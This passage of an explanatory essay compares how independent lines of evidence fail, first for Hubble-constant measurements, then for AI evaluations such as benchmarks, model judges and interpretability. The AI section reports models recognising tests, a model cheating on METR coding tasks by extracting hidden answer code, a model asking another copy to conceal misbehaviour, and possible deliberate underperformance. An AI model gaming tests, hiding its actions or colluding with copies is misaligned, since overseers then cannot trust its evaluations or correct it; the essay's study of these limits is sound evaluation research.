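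The specialists chose the methods by secret ballot before calculating a combined value, which made it harder to select methods for their results. This protected the choice only partly, because they already knew many of the methods' individual results. They also accounted for known sources of shared error. For example, an error in the distance to the galaxy NGC 4258 would affect the many other distances that use it as a reference point, so the calculation treats those distances as partly dependent.

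The result, published in April 2026, is 73.50 ± 0.81 km/s/Mpc. This is 7.1 standard errors above the value from the microwave background, so chance isn't a plausible explanation if the stated uncertainties cover every source of error. The specialists then looked for a single fault that could explain the difference.

| Version of the calculation | H₀ (km/s/Mpc) |
|---|---|
| Full network | 73.50 ± 0.81 |
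| Without Cepheids | 72.51 ± 1.30 |
| Without the Hubble Space Telescope | 73.75 ± 1.33 |
| Without the James Webb Space Telescope | 73.00 ± 0.86 |
| Route 1: Cepheids and type Ia supernovae, without NGC 4258 | 73.11 ± 0.92 |
| Route 2: NGC 4258, red giants, megamasers and the graininess of galaxies' light | 73.43 ± 1.80 |

Most of these versions share a lot of data, so they would give similar values even if the shared data were wrong. The last two rows are the stronger test because the two routes share no measurements. An error specific to Cepheids or type Ia supernovae can't affect the second route, which by itself gives a value 3.4σ above the microwave background value.

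The specialists conclude that no single overlooked fault in one method or dataset can remove the discrepancy, and that several faults would have to push in the same direction to do so. Their evidence supports this for faults that belong to one method, but it is weaker against a fault that affects every local method. If our part of the universe contains less matter than average and so expands faster, every local method could measure the surrounding region correctly and still give the wrong expansion rate for the universe as a whole. Using two routes wouldn't reveal this error, although explanations of this kind have their own problems.

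### The ladder against the rest

*Dissecting the Hubble tension* (Pantos and Perivolaropoulos, 2026) groups the evidence differently. It takes 88 measurements that don't use the sound horizon and compares those that depend on a distance ladder with the rest.

| Group | Measurements | Average H₀ (km/s/Mpc) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance ladder | 30 | 72.73 ± 0.39 |
| Local, assuming ΛCDM | 33 | 67.61 ± 0.96 |
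| Local, not assuming ΛCDM | 16 | 71.03 ± 0.69 |
| Early-universe data without the sound horizon | 9 | 69.07 ± 0.44 |
| All except the ladder | 58 | 69.37 ± 0.34 |

The ladder's average is 6.5σ above the average of the other 58. Many of the measurements share data or methods, and when Pantos and Perivolaropoulos allow for this, the gap falls to 3.9σ. They describe the dispute as between the ladder and everything else, rather than between the nearby universe and the early universe. That would make an unrecognised fault in the ladder more plausible, though they also think ΛCDM could be wrong.

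The 58 opposing measurements are less varied than their number suggests. The average gives more weight to precise measurements, and based on the errors in the table, the nine early-universe ones have about 60% of the weight. Without them, the other 49 average about 69.9 and the gap shrinks to roughly 4.2σ, before any allowance for shared errors. Also, 42 of the 58 assume ΛCDM, which could bias many of them in the same direction if it misdescribes how the universe has expanded.

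The ladder measurements have a similar weakness. They vary less than their stated errors would lead us to expect. Pantos and Perivolaropoulos suggest three possible explanations. The reassuring one is that the stated errors are too large. The others are that the measurements share errors, or that researchers tend to publish values close to those already accepted.

This analysis counts megamasers and a method based on the expanding surfaces of type II supernovae among "the rest". The network includes megamasers in its main result and the supernova method in an alternative version. The supernova method gives 74.9 ± 2.7, close to the ladder's value, although it doesn't use a ladder. So the two analyses disagree partly about how to group such methods.

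### Four criteria, different verdicts

If we judge methods by assumption independence, the most weight goes to the 16 local measurements that use neither a ladder nor ΛCDM, because they avoid the main assumptions of both sides. If we take the stated errors at face value, their average of 71.03 is about 2σ below the ladder value and nearly 5σ above the microwave background value. But the individual results run from 65.9 to 75.5, and Pantos and Perivolaropoulos think the group doesn't clearly favour either side. We can know that these methods avoid two doubtful assumptions without knowing how accurate they are.

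The network provides better evidence by the standard of failure independence. Its two routes share no data, and its main calculation includes estimates of the errors that different measurements share. A fault in one kind of star or one telescope is therefore unlikely to explain the high value. There could still be an error that affects all local methods, or one in the microwave background calculation.

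Whether the results are confirmationally independent depends on the hypothesis. For the hypothesis that the local expansion rate is near 73, the second route adds almost as much support as it would have without the first, because the two share few known errors. Another Cepheid study with the same reference galaxies would add less. Support for the hypothesis that ΛCDM is wrong also depends on the value of 67 being correct, and more local measurements can't rule out an error in that value.

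Explanatory independence can justify comparing two methods that might fail the other criteria. Some astronomers suspected that the Hubble telescope blurred Cepheids together with neighbouring stars. This could make them look too bright, and therefore too close, which would raise H₀. The Webb telescope takes sharper images, so astronomers could use it to test this explanation with the same kind of star and much of the same ladder. Including Webb's data slightly raised the network's value of H₀. The two sets of Cepheid observations share most of their possible faults, but the Webb data ruled out blurring, one of the most plausible.

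### Changing one rung or the whole method

Matarese and McCoy explain why astronomers need both similar and very different methods. If two ladders that differ in only one rung disagree, the fault is probably in that rung, whereas a disagreement between very different methods could come from almost anywhere. Astronomers compared two similar ladders by replacing Cepheids with red giants. In 2021, the red giant ladder gave 69.8 ± 1.7, between the two main values, which suggested that astronomers should look more closely at both kinds of star. But agreement between very different methods would have been stronger confirmation, so Matarese and McCoy conclude that neither kind of comparison should always take priority.

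They reject the stricter view that astronomers should rely on agreement between very different methods only after similar methods agree. A good example supports the strict view. When a massive galaxy lies in front of a quasar (the bright centre of a distant galaxy), the quasar's light reaches us by several paths, and astronomers can calculate H₀ from the delays between them. In 2019, a team using this method reported 73.3, with an error of about 2%. The result attracted attention because the method has almost nothing in common with the Cepheid method. But its small error depended on an assumption about how mass is distributed in the galaxy in front. When researchers relaxed this assumption and added information from other galaxies, they got 67.4, with an error of about +4/−3. A more recent value, 71.6 ± 3.6, is compatible with either side of the dispute.

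The example shows that independence can't compensate for a method that nobody yet understands well, but it doesn't show that similar methods must agree first. An uncertain method can still provide weak evidence if the calculation assumes a realistically large error for it.

The network comes closer to meeting the stricter requirement than the evidence of 2021 did. Distances from red giants now typically differ from the network's combined distances by only about 1.4%. Removing Cepheids lowers H₀, but much of the drop comes from losing 20 of the 55 supernovae that calibrate the scale. The drop is only 0.35 when both calculations use the same supernovae. Two teams that used another kind of giant star still disagree, with H₀ values of 67.8 and 74.7.

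Matarese and McCoy also warn against pooling all the results. Four decades of published values for H₀ form a single peak that looks like precise agreement, and the disagreement appears only when the results are separated by method. Separating them requires judging which methods are likely to share errors, and the two 2026 analyses differ on this.

New measurements would help most if they avoided the ladder and could be analysed without ΛCDM. Gravitational waves, ripples in space from colliding stars and black holes, are promising because their strength indicates the distance to the collision without Cepheids or supernovae. Pantos and Perivolaropoulos recommend analysing them both with and without ΛCDM. If such methods settle near 67, that will point to a fault in the ladder, and if they settle near 73, to a problem with ΛCDM.

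## Do methods for evaluating AI systems fail independently?

Several kinds of evidence bear on what an AI system can do and how it will behave. Nobody seems to have measured how often these kinds of evidence are wrong together, which would be hard to do because testers seldom know the true answer. Researchers have measured how often language models make the same mistakes, including when they grade other models' work, but that is a narrower question.

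### Six kinds of evidence

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. It is easy to repeat, but the questions may have been in a model's training data. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, in which researchers hid one of the answer options and models guessed it more than half the time. The items may also be faulty. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a model for finding security flaws in code. The model's benchmark score fell from 68% to about 3% after researchers removed duplicated and mislabelled examples.

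Testers can instead give the model long tasks and compare its success with the time skilled people need. These tasks are closer to real work, but they often contain unintended shortcuts. In *expert probing*, specialists question or attack the model in search of a dangerous ability. Finding one proves that the model has it, but specialists may miss an ability because they run out of time or ideas.

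Trials of people working with the system can reveal effects that tests of the model alone would miss. In one controlled study that *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Asking participants only for their opinions would have given the wrong answer. Trials can also mislead if the volunteers differ from real users, or if a newer model has replaced the one tested.

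Researchers can also analyse a model's internals, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists four ways this can go wrong. The estimate may change with the dataset or random seed. Even the best available explanation may fit poorly, or several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. The researcher may also have measured something other than what she claims. For example, she might read from a model's internal activity whether a sentence is about France, and wrongly conclude that the model uses this information. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of these methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and useful for prediction, and finds none meets all three standards.

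Finally, AI systems can be evaluated using records from their use. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains the weaknesses of such records using self-driving cars as an example. California's reports record how often the automated system disengaged during testing, but companies test on different roads, and a disengagement doesn't necessarily mean there was danger. National crash reports can include the same crash twice and omit how many miles the cars drove. One study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo cars accounted for mileage, but its conclusion still depends on choosing a fair comparison with human drivers. The company also usually controls the data, which makes the choice of what to record another problem.

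### Faults that cut across methods

Some of these faults, such as an unfair comparison with human drivers, affect only one method, but others can affect several at once. The table gives a rough judgement of how exposed each method is to four of these shared faults, based on how the methods work and not on measurement.

| Fault | Benchmarks | Timed tasks | Expert probing | Trials with people | Internals | Records from use |
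|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model recognises a test | high | high | high | some | some | low |
| Test items leaked into training data | high | some | low | low | low | low |
| Items or scoring are faulty | high | high | some | some | some | some |
| Testers fail to draw out the model's abilities | high | high | high | some | some | some |

The top row matters most for questions about dangerous behaviour. If a dangerous model recognises every behavioural test and behaves well during each one, adding more tests of the same kind won't expose it.

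Some evidence suggests that models notice when they are being tested. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment, but doesn't say how often. Records from deployment are less exposed to this problem because the system is actually in use, but they can fail in a related way if a model hides what it did. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported to METR, the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

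METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught such behaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring works. METR might worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A clean record is weak evidence of good behaviour if a model that hides its misbehaviour would have one too.

Analysing a model's internals could help here because it doesn't rely entirely on the model's behaviour. A researcher might find signs that the model distinguishes tests from real use. But she would still have to run it on inputs she chose, and the model might recognise those as tests too.

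The failure in the bottom row of the table makes models look weaker than they are. If testers use poor prompts or give the model too few tools, its benchmark scores and its results on timed tasks will both be too low. The results will then agree, but users may find that the model is more capable than either method suggested. Leaked test items usually make scores too high, so a low score is stronger evidence than a high one when leakage is the main worry. The reverse is true when the main worry is poor prompting.

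### One test, three answers

METR's main measure is the *50% time horizon*, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

METR caught the model cheating more often than it had caught any public model tested with the same set-up. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts.

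| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts by the same model. Excluding the cheating also left METR without data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust.

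If the target is what the model could do without cheating, counting every cheat as a failure should give an underestimate, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly, and counting every cheat as a success should give an overestimate. Because these biases are opposite, the true value probably lies between the two figures, as long as METR caught all the cheating. But a range from 11 to more than 270 hours is too wide to be much use.

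METR therefore used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model's abilities in software and research weren't far beyond those of existing models. Undetected cheating on those benchmarks would be unlikely to explain this conclusion, since cheating would make the model look more capable. Poor prompting or deliberate underperformance could explain it, and either might also affect METR's own tasks. The trend is a reasonable basis for a prior, but it isn't a second measurement of this model.

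### Models that mark other models

Many benchmarks require free-text answers, which developers often grade with a language model. If the grading model makes the same mistakes as the model it is grading, it will mark wrong answers as correct.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a statistic for how similar two models' mistakes are. Simple agreement won't do, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. Let c_obs be the observed rate of agreement and c_exp the rate expected from independent models with the same accuracy. The statistic is

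κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

κ is 0 if the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 if they always agree. For example, suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option 1.3% of the time (20% of 20%, divided by three), so their expected agreement, c_exp, is about 65%. If they actually agree on 79% of questions, κ is (0.79 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.4. Unlike the coincident-failure ratio, κ counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

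Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions. Each model answered every question in both multiple-choice and free-text form. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each judge, and the judges marked the free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. After allowing for the models' real accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. A Qwen judge scored a small Qwen model at 71% and a larger Llama model at 67%, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice questions (51% to 41%).

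Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a simpler measure, how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with the 33% expected if models chose wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but accurate models made similar errors even when their companies and designs differed.

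Kim and colleagues then graded models using other models' answers as the key. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. The overrating depends on shared errors. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of four-option questions and a weaker model on 60%. If their errors were independent, they would give the same answer on about 51% of questions, so the judge would underrate the weaker model. But if both are right on 56% of questions and both wrong on 16%, and they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both get wrong, the judge scores the weaker model at about 66%.

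Models with nothing else in common can still share wrong answers more often than random guessing predicts, though, because a tempting wrong option can attract them all, just as it attracts students. Faulty answer keys also make errors look shared. If 3% of a test's keys are wrong, they cause about 7% of the recorded mistakes of a model that is really wrong on 30% of questions, but about half of those of a model that is really wrong on only 3%. Two very accurate models will then seem to share many mistakes because both gave right answers that the key marked wrong. Faulty keys could explain part of the trend towards more similar errors, but not the bias of judges towards similar models.

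### How many judges is a panel worth?

An obvious remedy is to use a panel of judges from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested one with nine models from seven families. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the *effective number* of independent judges in a panel of n is

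n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

Kohli measured the correlation between the judges' errors (φ) at 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9 / 4.1). Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%.

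Some items may have been hard for every judge, as some inputs were hard for all of Knight and Leveson's programmers. To account for this, Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed about them, but difficulty measured this way explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. Difficulty could matter more than this suggests, because the items that are hard for people may not be the ones that are hard for models. The majority view may also be a poor standard for ambiguous sentences, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

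Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models as judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Each judge picked the better of two responses, and the table gives the results on 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark. Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
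| Open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five open-weight ones | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three judges in the middle row come from different companies, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Each was wrong on about 8% of pairs, and two of them were both wrong on roughly 5%, so even a few per cent of faulty labels could account for a good part of the excess. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of faulty labels by randomly changing up to 10% of the labels, which barely altered the correlation. But they used a panel of open-weight judges, whose many real mistakes would make faulty labels less noticeable.

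Leading and open-weight models shared few errors, so mixing them raised the effective number. The mixed panel was still less accurate than the three leading judges on RewardBench, because five of its members were much weaker. On a second dataset, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel did better (71% against 68%). Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be, but it does show how far a tester can overstate her evidence by counting every vote separately. In up to 28% of their comparisons, counting votes separately made one system seem significantly better than another, while a test that treated each pair as one observation found no significant difference.

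Choosing judges from different model families does not reliably prevent shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data, measured an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Its panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet it beat every individual judge. In Kohli's data, family made little difference, and the most similar pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model.

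According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, models from different companies may still learn from much the same public text and code, and share training methods or tools, which could explain why they fail together. The paper recommends adding other kinds of checks, such as mathematical proofs and conventional programs that look for specific flaws. These don't share a language model's blind spots for the flaws they cover, but they can't detect a mistake in the specification they check against. The paper's main claim is that models from one source fail together when they write, defend and test software, but it acknowledges that this has not been measured across all three roles.

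### Proposals that ask for diverse methods

Three proposals build a requirement for diversity into AI evaluation, and none has yet been tested by counting coincident failures.

*Verdict Tier 4* is part of a framework for grading claims about how a model works internally. It calls a claim "triangulated" if methods whose failure modes don't overlap support the same mechanism. Researchers must name at least two methods, state their assumptions and report how far the methods pick out the same parts of the model. They must also test the claim on other data or model sizes, and confirm at least two predictions using different methods.

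These checks are useful, but the required reports cover assumptions and agreement, and neither shows how often the methods fail together. Even the assumptions may be hard to find. *Position* (2026), a small audit of hand-picked interpretability papers, found that none had a section on the assumptions needed for its causal claims.

The framework's strongest example is *induction heads*, parts of a language model that continue a repeated pattern. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text, they help the model predict "Lovelace" when "Ada" appears again. Researchers have examined the weights of these heads, watched the heads develop during training, and disabled them to see what changes. Disabling a head can put the model into an unnatural state, but this can't distort a reading of its weights, so these methods seem to have different failure modes.

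In a second, weaker example, one manual and two automated analyses identified the parts of the model GPT-2 Small that work out who receives something in a sentence. All three replace some of the model's internal activity with activity from another input, or estimate the effect of doing so. *Verdict Tier 4* itself describes two variants of this technique as closer to replication than to triangulation.

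Sakhawat and colleagues apply Campbell and Fiske's matrix to language models. Their traits are the model's position on an issue, the range of views it can express and its stability. Their methods are different ways of asking, such as a direct question, a paraphrase, another language or an assigned persona. They haven't filled the matrix with data, and they exclude code, logic and arithmetic. The design could expose a result that depends on wording. But every method prompts the same model with text and converts the output into coordinates with the same kind of software, so a model that recognised the test could give misleading answers to all of them.

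*EviDial* (2026) does fill such a matrix, using judgements made under five protocols about whether each of nine symptoms of depression can be assessed. Judgements of the same symptom under different protocols correlated at 0.74, and judgements of different symptoms under the same protocol at 0.31. This is the pattern Campbell and Fiske wanted, although *EviDial* rightly says that it doesn't confirm validity. As with the mountain rescue recruits, errors shared by the protocols could have raised the 0.74 correlation.

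The third proposal concerns machine consciousness, where there are no known answers to calibrate against. *Triangulating Evidence for Machine Consciousness Claims* (Hughes and Nguyen, 2026) combines four streams of evidence: the model's answers to questions about itself, analysis of its internals, tests of whether its answers change as predicted when conditions change, and ratings by people to estimate how much a human-like style affects their impressions. Hughes and Nguyen tried the scheme on GPT-5.2 Pro in February 2026, but ran only the questions and the changed-conditions tests because they had no access to the model's internals and hadn't recruited raters.

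The model scored 0.80 out of 1, which is its average across five wordings of each question minus a penalty for inconsistency. The penalty can catch an erratic fault, like the loose wire in the pipe detector, but not a constant bias, like the stuck switch. The model then failed all four tests of changed conditions. In one, its answers followed leading suggestions about its own nature that it should have resisted. These failures are a good reason to distrust the score of 0.80, which would have looked solid on its own.

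Both streams still share an important fault, because GPT-5.2 Pro marked its own answers. Hughes and Nguyen acknowledge this and recommend using human raters and judges from other model families. They gave no estimate of the probability of consciousness, because their own rule excludes one when ratings are missing. Even a complete run would include fewer than four separate methods, since the ratings only correct for people's impressions and the changed-conditions tests ask the same model more questions. Analysis of the model's internals is the only stream that wouldn't depend mainly on what the model writes.
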